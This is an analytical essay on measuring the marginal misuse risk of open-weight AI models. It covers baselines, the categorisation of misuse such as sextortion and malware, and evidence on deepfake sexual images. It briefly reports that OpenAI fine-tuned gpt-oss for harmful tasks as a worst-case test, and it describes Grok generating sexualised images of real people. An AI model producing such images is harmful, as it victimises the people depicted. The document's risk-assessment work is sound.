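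Developers have not settled on one baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates "pre-AI" baselines, such as the technology of 2023, from "post-AI" baselines, which include the most dangerous models already available. The paper reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which kind they referred to. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list other possible baselines, including human performance and the company's own previous model.

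OpenAI's preparations for releasing gpt-oss show how much judgement goes into choosing what to compare a model with. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how the company fine-tuned gpt-oss for harmful tasks before release, to see how dangerous somebody else could make it. OpenAI compared the results with three open models already available, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, but did not give those models the same harmful training. That probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, since a criminal could fine-tune the other three as well.

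For the closed baseline, OpenAI used a version of its o3 model that tried to help with every request. The company treated this as an upper limit on what an attacker could get from the real service through jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. This choice has the opposite effect, probably making the gap between open and closed access look narrower than it is, because most attackers would get less than the upper limit from the closed service. Both choices are defensible, but someone who read only the final verdict wouldn't know about either.

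A comparison also goes out of date as people fine-tune the model and rivals publish better ones. Tse and colleagues want developers to retest whenever the training, the tools or the form of release changes materially.

### Future defences and stated assumptions

In the fifth step, the analyst asks how easily people could defend against the new risk. The third step covered existing defences, but banks, police forces and software companies will respond to a new threat, sometimes by using the same models. Kapoor and colleagues mention disinformation detectors and better fuzzers, which are programs that feed software many unusual inputs to find flaws.

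In the invented example, suppose that banks start to delay the first payment to any new account, halving the success rate of every attempt. With the release, the number of frauds a year falls from 2,200 to 1,100, and the number that the release adds compared with existing open models falls from 75 to about 38. The delay prevents 1,100 frauds a year, whereas keeping the weights private would have prevented 75. With real numbers, keeping the weights private could easily prevent more harm than an outside defense, especially if the harm is hard to block, but an analyst who looked only at the model would not consider defenses such as the payment delay.

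Leaving out this step overstates the risk by assuming defenders will never react. Doing it badly can understate the risk, by counting defences that somebody could build but nobody has agreed to pay for. Many of these defences depend on cooperation between organisations with different interests. A developer of image models, for instance, may need help from social media companies and from sites that share altered models. Kapoor and colleagues accept that their framework can identify opportunities for defence but cannot make anyone act on them.

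The sixth step is to state the uncertainties and assumptions, because an assumption that seems too obvious to mention can affect the result more than anything else in the calculation. The fraud example assumed that criminals make 100,000 attempts whatever models they have. If the new model is so cheap to run that they make 150,000, then 3,300 frauds would succeed, and the release would add 1,175 to the number under existing open models instead of 75.

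If analysts skip the step of stating their assumptions, they can reach opposite conclusions without knowing why. Two analysts who disagree only about the number of attempts could end up arguing about how well the model writes emails instead. Other assumptions worth stating include how fast models will improve, how quickly criminals will adopt them and how far the cost of running them will fall.

### Seven studies and their scores

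Kapoor and colleagues used the six steps to score earlier research. They chose one study for each of seven kinds of misuse and judged whether it addressed each step clearly, partly or not at all. Each study had to discuss openness but did not have to compare open models with anything else.

| Misuse studied | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defences | Marginal risk | Ease of defence | Assumptions |
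|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spear phishing | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| Cyberattacks | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Disinformation | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Biological weapons | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Voice-cloning scams | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Sexual images made without consent | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No |
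| Child sexual abuse material | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Six of the seven studies were incomplete. Almost all described the threat clearly, but four offered no evidence of marginal risk. The disinformation study, for example, showed that models make propaganda cheaper to write but did not cover the cost of distributing it through believable accounts, which Kapoor and colleagues think is likely to be much larger.

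The one complete study, by Thiel and colleagues (2023), dealt with computer-generated child sexual abuse material. For a baseline, they found that less than 1 per cent of the material on the forums they examined was photorealistic and computer-generated. They traced most of the computer-generated material to the open Stable Diffusion models, and they reviewed the available defences and their weaknesses. Their work shows that researchers can complete all six steps, at least when the misuse leaves traces they can count.

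The seven studies were hand-picked and are not a representative sample of the research, and their scores involve judgement. The study of cyberattacks got "partly" for existing defences because it gave some examples, such as paying people to report software flaws. The spear-phishing study got "no", although it also briefly discussed some defences. A different scorer might have marked some of the studies differently, but is unlikely to have found good evidence of marginal risk in most of them.

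### The spear-phishing study

Spear phishing is fraud that uses messages written for a particular victim. An ordinary phishing email might tell thousands of people that their bank account has a problem, while a spear-phishing email might mention the victim's employer and a conference she attended last week. Personal details make the message more convincing but take time to find and use. Hazell argued in 2023 that language models could do much of this work, letting criminals run far larger spear-phishing campaigns.

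The study did well on the first step because it described emails that appear personal and a low-skilled criminal who plans the campaign himself but uses a model to write them. It received partial credit for existing risk because it gave examples of successful scams but did not estimate how much harm spear phishing does to society.

Kapoor and colleagues found that the study included little analysis of existing defences, such as how well the protections in email services and operating systems work. This also weakened the fourth step, because the study did not show how emails written with an open model would get past those protections. It earned partial credit for ease of defence by discussing defensive uses of AI and how to govern foundation models, but no credit for its assumptions. Its argument depends on existing defences failing and is weaker if such messages were already cheap to write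 without AI, but the study examined neither point.

Under the framework, a paper showing that models help to scale up spear phishing counts as having no evidence of marginal risk, because it shows only that models help with the writing. It does not show that the emails reach their victims, or that open models add more risk than closed ones. The developer of a closed model might also fail to notice the abuse, because the text of a phishing email is usually harmless and the harm is in the link or attachment, which the model never receives. A model that refused to write any persuasive personal email would be useless to honest marketers.

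A closed service can look at a customer's requests together. An account that writes 5,000 messages in the name of 50 different finance directors is suspicious even if each message looks innocent. This is a reason to expect some marginal risk from openness. How much depends on how often closed services catch such accounts, which the study did not try to measure.

### What an incomplete score means

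Kapoor and colleagues say explicitly that a study is not flawed just because its assessment is incomplete in this sense. If engineers show that a new car can reach 200 miles an hour, their result can be correct even though it doesn't show how many more people will die on the roads. Similarly, a study with an incomplete assessment does not by itself show that open models have increased the risk to society.

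Completing the missing steps may also support the original worry. Researchers could test Hazell's claim by sending model-written emails through real spam filters, with permission from the recipients' employers, and might find that more of them get through.

Researchers have been slow to fill these gaps, so the framework has helped describe the question much more than answer it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written for governments by a large group of experts, noted broad agreement that people should judge open models by marginal risk, but also that most research did not measure it. In 2026, Tse and colleagues still found that most evaluations did not compare models systematically with a baseline. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much risk open models will add compared with closed ones.

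### Small additions and a rising baseline

The most common objection to measuring marginal risk is that small additions can build up. Suppose ten developers publish models one after another, and each model adds 75 frauds a year to the previous total. Together they add 750 frauds a year, though every developer has truthfully reported a small marginal risk. The 2025 safety report calls this the "boiling frog" problem, after the frog that supposedly stays in a pot because the water heats up slowly.

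*marginal risk is bs*, an essay from the newsletter The Real AI, describes two ways that testing for marginal risk can understate the total. A developer whose next model would add too much risk can reach the same level through several smaller releases, each of which passes the test. And if ten companies each add the same small amount of risk in the same month, the total rises ten times as fast as any of them reports. The essay is about advanced AI in general, but both points apply to open releases, perhaps more strongly, because nobody can take back the earlier ones.

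The usual reply is to keep measuring the added risk but also set a fixed limit on total risk. The 2025 safety report recommends that companies or regulators decide how much total risk is tolerable before they compare models. Analysts can also use an old baseline, such as the technology of 2023, alongside the current one to show the accumulated change. Total risk does not have to rise with every release, since better defences can reduce it.

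However, once the total risk is close to a fixed limit, the next developer has to hold back a model that adds very little, even though the developers responsible for most of the risk have already published theirs. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts something like this outcome. It says that comparisons with other available models can be useful, but rejects making an open release depend on comparison with earlier ones, a practice it calls a "slippery slope".

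The objection seems to show that the newest open model should never be the only baseline, but it gives no reason to stop calculating differences, because the accumulated risk is itself a difference from an older baseline.

### Whether other people's recklessness is an excuse

Some critics object to marginal risk on moral grounds. The Real AI's essay uses the example of a laboratory with security so bad that it has a 1 per cent chance each month of starting a pandemic. Learning that another laboratory is equally careless would not make the first one's conduct acceptable.

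Marginal risk measures how much an action changes, which is a separate matter from blame. Williams and colleagues illustrate the difference with a man who works in five asbestos mines during his life, when exposure in any two of them is enough to make him ill. Each mine's owner can correctly say that the man would have become ill anyway, but courts in some countries would still hold every owner liable. Similarly, a developer could add almost nothing to the total harm and still have behaved badly.

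A company's excuse that a similar model is already available also tends to rest on a poor estimate of the risk its release adds. According to Williams and colleagues, the release adds no misuse risk only if criminals know about the other model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both together. They think the first two conditions are questionable and the third is unlikely, since models with different strengths can do more in combination. A famous company's release might therefore add real risk even if an obscure model of equal skill has been online for months.

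The essay's critics are also right that adding up the risks of several releases exaggerates the total when each release alone would be enough to cause the same harm, because those risks overlap. The essay acknowledges this in a footnote.

### When missing evidence looks like safety

A framework that requires evidence can make an unstudied risk look small. If four of seven studies contain no evidence of marginal risk, a hurried reader might conclude that the risk does not exist. Kapoor and colleagues warn against this conclusion, and add that low marginal risk today does not prove that the risk will stay low as models and defences change.

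The paper that introduced the framework shows how easy it is to read too much into a lack of known misuse. It concluded that open models added little risk when used to search for software flaws, partly because similar tools already existed and partly because no criminals were known to have succeeded with an open model. The existence of similar tools is a sound reason, but the lack of known cases is a weaker one because misuse of an open model on a private machine rarely comes to anyone's attention.

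One remedy is to report "unknown" separately from "low" and to state what evidence would resolve it. For spear phishing, that evidence might come from a test against real email filters. An analyst could also give a range, such as 50 to 1,500 extra frauds a year. A range is less satisfying than a single number, but it lets a decision-maker see how much could go wrong.

### Threats nobody has named

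The framework's first step is to name a threat, so it cannot assess threats that nobody has thought of. Kapoor and colleagues list this among its limits and expect that people will need other methods too. An assessor could correctly find low marginal risk in all seven categories and still miss an eighth that criminals discover.

Developers can look for new kinds of misuse after release, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Meta was the only company in its review to commit to scanning for new risks once a model was in use. A developer that discovers a new risk after releasing an open model can't withdraw the weights, but it can still warn the people who can defend against the threat.

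### Benefits on the other side

The paper that introduced the framework acknowledges that it measures only risk, so it cannot determine whether a developer should publish a model. It does not weigh the marginal benefits of openness against the marginal risks, or count what people lose when a developer keeps a useful model closed. The 2025 safety report recommends that governments weigh these benefits and risks, but says that countries will probably reach different answers because their priorities differ.

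Because the risk is estimated separately from the benefits, people who disagree about the value of open science can still agree on how many extra frauds to expect. But anyone who then weighs the risk against the benefits has to measure both from the same baseline, whether that is the latest open model or a world with no open models. A developer who argues that its model adds little risk because equally good open models already exist should admit that it probably adds little benefit for the same reason.

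### Who has to prove what

Where evidence is lacking, Kapoor and colleagues put most of the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. They think governments should consider further intervention once research has shown that marginal risks are significant, and should impose heavy compliance costs on open developers only with good justification. They also worry that a law making open developers responsible for all later misuse might be impossible to obey, because these developers cannot monitor how people use their models.

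Others would put the burden on the developer, because evidence of harm may appear only after release, which nobody can reverse. The 2025 safety report calls this an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may impose measures that prove useless, and governments that wait may be too late to do anything. It notes that some risk management schemes add protections when new evidence of danger appears, while others require the developer to provide evidence of safety before release.

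Both sides can accept the same estimate of marginal risk and still disagree about what to do when that estimate is very uncertain. It seems reasonable for the answer to depend on the harm. If an open model helps with invoice fraud, banks can measure the losses and respond within months. But if it helps somebody start a pandemic, the first good evidence of marginal risk might be the outbreak.

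## How should misuse be sorted into categories?

A model might help with both invoice fraud and an engineered pandemic, but different people attempt them and different people could stop them. Analysts therefore have to apply the six steps to one kind of misuse at a time, which requires first deciding what counts as one kind. Researchers have defined the categories in several ways, and their choice can change how a release is judged.

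### Why one verdict on misuse says little

Kapoor and colleagues assessed two kinds of misuse. They found that open models added little risk when people used them to search for software flaws, but judged that they already added considerable risk when people used them to turn photographs of real people into sexual images without their consent. Photoshop users had made such images for years, but people could now fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and anyone who obtained the fine-tuned model could use it without much skill.

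A single rating of "moderate", halfway between the two verdicts, would be wrong about both kinds of misuse. A government that relied on it would worry too much about models finding software flaws and too little about them producing sexual images. The verdicts date from February 2024, and models have become far better at hacking since, but averaging newer verdicts would still hide the difference between the two risks.

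Adding up the harms doesn't work well either. Suppose a release would add 75 invoice frauds and 2,000 faked sexual images a year, and raise the yearly chance of a deliberately started epidemic by 1 in 100,000 (all invented numbers). These harms have no common unit. The analyst could put a price on each, but his total would depend heavily on his guess about the cost of an epidemic. The frauds, at $20,000 each, come to $1.5 million a year. The added epidemic risk comes to $10 million a year if he values an epidemic at $1 trillion, and $100 million if he values it at $10 trillion.

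Separate estimates for each category are also more useful to defenders. A bank can act on an estimate of the risk of invoice fraud, and a company that makes DNA to order can act on an estimate of the risk of biological weapons, but neither can do much with a single estimate for all misuse.

A developer has only one decision to make, because it can't publish the weights for translators and keep them from blackmailers. It therefore has to combine the categories, but it can do so at the end and keep the separate results in view. If nearly all the added risk comes from sexual images, for example, the developer might be able to remove nudity from the training data and still publish the model. It could easily miss that option if it looked only at a total.

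### What the main schemes sort on

Kapoor and colleagues took the seven categories they scored from a survey of what people had written about open models, so the list reflects the worries of the time. The categories are also uneven in size. Biosecurity and cybersecurity are whole fields, while a voice-cloning scam is one crime committed with one technique. Chemical weapons do not have a category.

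The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* has four chapters on malicious use, divided by broad area of harm: AI-generated content and criminal activity, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks. The chapter on content and crime covers scams, fraud, blackmail and sexual images made without consent. This grouping suits a survey for governments, because all of these crimes can use generated text, sound or pictures. But it is too broad for the six steps, because the analyst would have to cover a professional fraudster and a pupil making fake nudes of a classmate with one description of a typical offender.

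An older scheme sorts misuse by the target of the attack. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) separates threats to digital, physical and political security. Digital threats are attacks on computer systems, and physical threats are attacks on people or infrastructure, for instance with drones. Political threats are attacks on a society's ability to hold free and truthful debates. The three overlap, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge, since someone can hack a machine to injure people, or do either for political reasons.

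Their scheme helps people notice such links. It is less useful as a list of things to assess, because political security covers both a government spying on its citizens and someone faking a politician's speech, and better forgery detection would do nothing about the spying. A faked nude of a private person also has no obvious place in the scheme.

In *Generative AI Misuse*, Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) collected media reports of 191 cases between January 2023 and March 2024, and recorded what people did with a model (the tactic) separately from why they did it (the goal). This is useful because the same tactic often serves different goals, which can require different defences. People impersonated someone to commit fraud 22 times and to manipulate opinion 20 times. They made sexual images of adults for profit 11 times, for harassment 8 times, for fraud twice and to manipulate opinion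 once. A bank may be able to stop a payment to a fraudster who has cloned a company director's voice, but it cannot help a politician whose voice has been cloned to insult voters.

The numbers reflect what journalists reported. Cyberattacks make up about 1 per cent of the recorded goals, and none of the tactics concerns biological weapons. Marchal and colleagues warn that covert operations may be missing, so the counts are a poor guide to which harms are worst.

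The same four cases can end up in quite different places under each scheme.

| Case | Kapoor and colleagues | Safety report | Brundage and colleagues | Marchal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cloned voice asks a grandmother for money | Voice-cloning scams | Content and crime | Digital | Impersonation, for fraud |
| A cloned voice makes a candidate seem to insult voters | Disinformation | Influence and manipulation | Political | Impersonation, to manipulate opinion |
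| Malicious software shuts down a hospital | Cybersecurity | Cyberattacks | Digital, and physical if patients come to harm | Several tactics, for a cyberattack |
| A blackmailer threatens a man with a faked nude | Sexual images without consent | Content and crime | No obvious place | Sexual images, for fraud |

Marchal and colleagues also combine tactics and goals into what they call strategies. One example is making sexual images from people's public photos to blackmail them. Strategies come closer than anything else in these schemes to something an analyst could take through the six steps, because each describes what somebody does, to whom and why.

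### Four mechanisms that cut across the harms

Tse and colleagues list four "misuse risks" that come from openness itself. Three are familiar consequences of publishing the weights: the developer can no longer see how people use the model (loss of visibility), people who want to cause harm face lower barriers, and one person can remove the safeguards for many others (tamperability).

The fourth is that nobody can enforce the labelling of AI-generated content. A closed service can add a watermark (a hidden pattern) or a data tag to everything its model produces. People who run an open model themselves can leave out the label, and if the developer trained the model to add one, these users can usually retrain it not to.

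These four are mechanisms, or ways in which openness makes misuse easier, and each can contribute to many kinds of harm. They don't identify who is harmed or how. A developer that rated tamperability "high" in a risk assessment would not be telling readers whether to expect more fraud or more epidemics. Sorting misuse by mechanism also risks counting the same crime several times. A blackmailer who strips the safeguards from an image model, runs it at home and leaves its pictures unlabelled has used at least three of the mechanisms to commit one crime.

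Each mechanism matters more for some harms than for others. Labels help a good deal against political deception, since a journalist who finds a watermark can warn readers that a video is fake. They help much less against blackmail, where the victim often knows the picture is fake and is afraid of what others will believe. They hardly help against someone looking for flaws in software.

Types of misuse also differ in how easily a developer can spot them. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a closed developer may not be able to tell a criminal's search for software flaws from a legitimate one, so being unable to see such requests matters less. A request to undress somebody in a photograph is much easier to recognise. Image abuse also faces lower barriers than misuse of the largest language models. According to Kapoor and colleagues, many prominent image models already ran on an iPhone or a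 MacBook in early 2024, so image forgers do not need the expensive hardware that holds back small groups working with the largest models.

Tse and colleagues keep a separate list of harms for setting risk thresholds, which includes cyber offence, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. An analyst can use the two lists together by taking one harm from this second list and checking how openness affects it through each of the four mechanisms.

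### A test for a usable category

Cases of misuse belong in the same category if the same kinds of people attempt them by the same route and defenders can stop them at the same chokepoints. A chokepoint is a step on the way to harm that defenders can still block, such as a payment or an order for DNA.

The actors determine what is possible without the open model, since a government, unlike a teenager, can pay experts. The route shows how much of the work a model could do. The chokepoints show who could prevent the harm if the developer did not. If the actors, route or chokepoints differ a lot within a category, any single answer the analyst gives for it will be wrong for some of the cases.

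The test is close to what the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide for developers. NIST advises them to write "threat profiles" that identify the actor, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, how much the model helps with each task, and the resulting harm. NIST stresses the whole chain because models often help with only some of the tasks, and existing barriers to the others may matter more. It also notes that one ability can need several profiles because, for example, a criminal group and a state might both automate the search for software flaws but use the results differently.

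No two crimes have exactly the same actors or route, so the analyst also has to decide when to stop splitting categories. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) classifies the actor alone by several attributes, each with its own tiers. Four attributes with three tiers each would give 81 kinds of actor, far more than anyone could assess separately. Splitting can also hide a large total increase in crime. A developer who divides 1,000 extra crimes evenly among 100 categories can truthfully say that no category grows by more than 10.

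A practical rule is to split a category only if assessing the two halves separately would give different results. Fake invoices for roofing and for printer paper can stay together because the same banks and email filters can stop both. Voice-cloning scams and spear phishing are harder to sort, because an email filter can't stop a phone call, but a bank can delay a suspicious payment however the fraudster made contact. An analyst could reasonably assess the two separately up to the payment and together after it.

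### Why "cybersecurity" fails the test

The "cybersecurity" category covers both writing malware (software made to do damage or steal data) and looking for flaws in other people's software. An attack can involve both, as when someone uses a new flaw to install malware, but many attacks need only one.

An attacker who writes malware still has to get it onto the victim's computer. This may not require a new software flaw, because the attacker can trick an employee into opening an emailed file or log in with a stolen password. Defenders can block the email, catch the file with antivirus software, or restore the damaged machines from backups. People with modest skills can commit much of this crime, and a model that writes working malware would help them with the part they find hardest.

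An attacker who finds a software flaw that nobody has repaired can break in without deceiving anyone. The main way to stop him is to repair the flaw, so the outcome depends heavily on who finds it first and how quickly users install the fix. Brundage and colleagues describe companies that pay outsiders to report flaws, which makes it more likely that a friendly researcher finds them first.

Openness therefore affects flaw-finding and malware-writing differently. Defenders can run the same open model on their own software and fix the flaws it finds, which offsets some of the help it gives attackers. A model that writes better malware is less useful to defenders, although they can use it to test their detection tools. An analyst who put both uses in one category could count the benefit from flaw-finding against the harm from malware.

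Even the paper that introduced the framework can cause this confusion. Under "cybersecurity," Kapoor and colleagues scored a study that mainly dealt with malware, but the case they worked through was about finding software flaws. They gave a verdict only on finding flaws, where they judged the marginal risk to be low. Someone who remembers the paper as finding that open models add little "cyber risk" is wrongly extending that verdict to malware.

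### Sextortion with altered images

Sextortion is blackmail that uses intimate images of a person to get money, more images or sexual acts from them. The images can be real, stolen or AI-generated, according to *The Urgent State of Sextortion* (2026) by NCJTC, a US criminal justice training centre. In October 2026, a Canadian national tipline said people were using AI to make sexual fakes of children and extort money from them (Desai, 2026, *AI is being used to make sexualized deepfakes of teens*).

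Extortion with AI-generated sexual images fits two of the usual categories. Kapoor and colleagues mention it under sexual images made without consent, which is what the model produces, while Marchal and colleagues list it under scams and fraud because of the criminal's goal. If the victim is under 18, the image also falls into a third category, child sexual abuse material.

By this test, sextortion seems to need its own category. In the bullying cases that Marchal and colleagues found, people made fake nudes of high-school students and passed them around. The harm comes from sharing the picture, so the school and the website can reduce it by getting the picture taken down. A blackmailer harms the victim by threatening to publish a picture and may never publish it, so a takedown can come too late, or there may be nothing to take down.

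The victims and offenders differ too. All the victims of sexual images in Marchal and colleagues' harassment cases were female, but boys were involved in 95 per cent of the sextortion reports in *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*, from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that works to remove child sexual abuse images. Thorn's *The state of sextortion in 2025* attributes financial sextortion largely to organised criminal networks that often target young men.

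Even sextortion is too broad a category, because some blackmailers don't want money. Thorn describes a sadistic form in which offenders, often in organised online groups, demand that victims hurt themselves or submit to violence. In testimony to the US Senate, Coffren (2025) distinguished offenders seeking money from those who want to control and degrade children. A payment company can interrupt sextortion only when the offender wants money.

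Real and altered images also need separate categories. In the older form of the crime, the blackmailer has to trick the victim into sending a nude picture. The IWF wants phones to block nudity for teenagers, which could stop a boy from taking or sending one. But the blocker on the boy's phone can't stop a blackmailer who can make a fake from an ordinary photograph on social media, because the boy doesn't have to send anything. This leaves the fairly narrow category of sextortion of teenagers for money with altered images.

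### A grid for comparing open and closed release

An analyst can compare an open release with a closed one using a grid that has a row for each category of misuse and six columns. The first two columns, actors and existing defences, come from the framework's early steps. The third lists the controls that a closed developer could apply but that nobody can be sure of applying after an open release, with the four mechanisms as a checklist. The fourth lists the chokepoints that remain no matter who runs the model. The fifth records how severe and how permanent the harm is, and the sixth records how good the evidence is for the whole row.

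Each row should also specify the kind of model. Özcan and colleagues found that among the ten most downloaded open text generators on Hugging Face, some were about 400 times the size of others, and concluded that such different models should not share one risk assessment. The sextortion row, shown here as a column to fit the page, is for an image model small enough to run on a good home computer.

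| Column | Sextortion of teenagers for money, with altered images |
|---|---|
| Actors | Often organised criminal networks; little technical skill needed once somebody has built the image tool |
| Existing defences | Helplines, image fingerprints, removal by platforms, criminal law |
| Closed-model controls lost | Filters on uploaded photos and requests for nudity, account bans, records that could help the police, labels on pictures |
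| Chokepoints left | First contact on social media, apps that sell altered images, the payment, the victim's decision to tell someone |
| Severity and reversibility | Grave for each victim and sometimes fatal; money may be recoverable, but a shared picture is hard to erase |
| Strength of evidence | Good that sextortion is rising, fair that some offenders use AI, weak on how many do and on the part played by open models |

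The most important safeguard lost with an open model is the filter on making the picture. A closed image service can refuse to undress a person in a photograph, and if the filter works, the blackmailer has to find another tool or go back to tricking victims. Losing labels matters less, because a label might help a boy convince his classmates that a picture is fake, but the threat could still frighten him into paying.

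Most of the crime takes place outside the model, so several points of intervention remain after an open release. Thorn found that 81 per cent of sextortion threats happened entirely online, and that social media, gaming sites and messaging apps had become the main places for finding and threatening young people. The companies that run these services can close a blackmailer's account even if he uses an image model at home. So far they have not done enough. AP's *As teen sextortion surges, US tech companies' choices make abuse harder* (2026) reports that their recent changes have not stopped the rise in sextortion, and that some of those changes have made young people more vulnerable.

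When a young person submits an intimate picture to Britain's Report Remove helpline, the service computes a code from it that acts as a fingerprint. Platforms can then find and remove copies without receiving the picture itself, according to CARE's *children report record numbers of online sextortion attempts* (2026). But a blackmailer with an image model can make a new fake that has no fingerprint on file. End-to-end encryption also prevents platforms from seeing what people send, since only the sender and recipient can read a message. Coffren told senators that it "blinds companies" to child sexual exploitation on their services.

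In December 2025, IWF's *AI nudification app ban and on-device protections for children welcomed* (2025) reported that Britain would ban "nudification" apps, which adds another possible chokepoint. The ban could reach companies that run an image model and sell the results, even if the model is open. It would do much less to stop a criminal who has the weights on his own computer. How much the ban would help against sextortion therefore depends on whether blackmailers mostly use apps or run models themselves.

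The evidence column is the hardest to fill in. CARE reports that young people sent Report Remove 1,894 reports in 2025, of which 394 followed blackmail attempts. For the same year, CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* counts 397 reports of pictures that the young person believed to be fake. These two groups of reports could overlap almost entirely or hardly at all, so the totals alone do not show how often blackmailers used fakes.

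There were 420 reports of fakes in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. CADE cautions that these include pictures edited without AI. The figures therefore don't show how many AI images were reported, or whether any of them came from an open model. To reduce this uncertainty, a helpline could publish how many blackmail reports involve fakes, and police could record which image tools they find on suspects' computers. Without such figures, an analyst should list the number of additional crimes due to open models as unknown.

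## How much do open models add to sexual image abuse, fraud and political deception?

In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models already added considerable risk of people making sexual images of others without their consent. They based this on scattered incidents and press reports. Researchers have since counted the models that people share for this purpose, and a closed service has had its own scandal, so this section goes through the six steps again. Fraud and political deception use some of the same technology, but the evidence on them is much thinner.

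### Sexual images of adults

Kapoor and colleagues described offenders as individuals or loose groups, often on Reddit or Telegram, who made sexual pictures of celebrities and people they knew. That description still fits, but offenders now need less skill. According to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, "nudifying" apps that used to alter still photographs can now make a sexual video of anyone whose picture is public. Users of these apps never handle a model's weights and may not know which model an app runs.

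Offenders were making sexual deepfakes with older, cruder techniques before they turned to foundation models. By 2020, people had used one Telegram bot to make more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) cites an 87 per cent rise in sexually explicit deepfakes from 2022 to 2023, and a survey in which 15 per cent of American high-school students had heard of one depicting somebody connected with their school. These figures cover every kind of tool, so they can't show how much of the rise came from open models.

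The main defence in 2024 was removal. StopNCII coordinates takedowns of known images across large platforms, which helps once a victim has found the picture. In May 2025 the United States passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish such images, including AI-generated ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. The Act does not cover someone who makes such an image and keeps it on their own computer.

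Early evidence of marginal risk, the fourth step, was suggestive at best. In a 2023 study for the research company Graphika, Lakatos compared how often social media comments pointed people to sites offering these images before and after open image models became widely available. The sites were drawing tens of millions of visitors, and Lakatos attributed the growth to open models. The study did not examine how many of those visitors would otherwise have used Photoshop or a closed model.

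Hawkins and colleagues, at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the records of every model on Civitai whose uploader had tagged it "Celebrity". These were derivatives, meaning modified copies of an open model published by someone other than its developer. Most were small add-on files that adjust a base model to reproduce one person's appearance. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 of them, with almost 15 million downloads since the site opened in November 2022. Uploaders used the "Celebrity" tag loosely. More than 1,000 of the models also had a tag for Instagram, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there.

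Hawkins and colleagues then sorted 15,349 derivatives of two model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, by hand. Just over 2,000 depicted an identifiable person, and 96 per cent of those people were women. The researchers found no sign that any of them had agreed to be depicted.

For ethical reasons the researchers never ran the models, so they inferred each one's purpose from its name, tags and description. Uploaders had tagged 14.5 per cent of the celebrity models "sexy" and well under 1 per cent "nude" or "nsfw" (not safe for work). But Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people, which gave uploaders a good reason to avoid explicit labels, so the share used for sexual images could be far higher. Downloads are also a poor measure of harm, since one person may download a model and never use it while another makes thousands of pictures with it.

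The timing of uploads is better evidence of what a new open model adds than their total number. Uploads of celebrity models jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, two years after the first Stable Diffusion. They reached almost 2,400 in December, when 44.3 per cent of the Flux add-ons on Civitai depicted identifiable people. This suggests that the older open models had not given these users everything they wanted. The jump overstates what Flux added, because some of the uploaders would have made a Stable Diffusion version if Flux had not existed, but it is still evidence against the argument that one more open image model changes nothing.

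On the fifth step, ease of defence, Kapoor and colleagues thought it was generally infeasible to stop the base models from spreading, because they run on ordinary devices and too many people have them, but that a crackdown on derivatives made for abuse was both feasible and warranted. Their main assumption, which nothing since has given reason to doubt, was that people would keep misusing the models already released, however good the safeguards in later ones.

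### Grok and the closed alternative

Kapoor and colleagues compared open image models with closed ones, whose developers can enforce limits on what the models generate. In early January 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI was not enforcing such limits on its chatbot, Grok. Users of the social network X replied to photographs of women, and in some cases children, asking Grok to strip the subject down to a bikini or less. Grok posted the results publicly under the original photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised pictures in eleven days. The estimate includes images of people in swimwear and does not separate real people from invented ones, so it does not show how many people were victims.

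The company first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. A few days later it announced that it had blocked edits that put real people into revealing clothing. It could impose these limits because every request ran on its own computers. It could also close the accounts of the worst offenders, and the police could ask for its records linking pictures to accounts. The developer of Stable Diffusion can do none of this when someone runs a copy of the model on their own laptop.

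Supporters of open models can fairly reply that keeping Grok's weights private did not protect those women while xAI left the feature on. Grok may even have been worse than an open model in one respect, because it made the picture and published it to an audience in a single step, whereas someone running a model at home still has to post the result. But because the model was closed, xAI could turn the feature off, and angry governments could press a single company to do so. IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* describes EU policymakers as "rightly outraged" that month.

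The marginal risk depends heavily on which closed service the analyst picks as the baseline, and when. An open image model added little risk compared with Grok in the first week of January, but if the baseline is a service that reliably refuses to undress people, the open model adds nearly all of the abuse that those refusals would have prevented.

### Child sexual abuse material

*Generative ML and CSAM* (Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, 2023) traced most computer-generated child sexual abuse material to Stable Diffusion, at a time when such material was still rare. It also explained that a surge would do harm even when the children pictured do not exist, because moderators and police would have to search through convincing fakes for real children who need help, and someone caught with real photographs could claim that they are synthetic. Pictures based on a real child's likeness victimise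 that child again.

One defence they proposed was for developers to remove known abuse images from their training data. In December 2023, Thiel reported finding more than 1,000 verified abuse images in a large dataset used to train systems such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 (Hendrix, 2023, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*). About a year later, according to Hawkins and colleagues, people were still downloading the base model of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. Most of these downloads surely had innocent purposes, but the case shows how long a mistake in an open model can stay in circulation.

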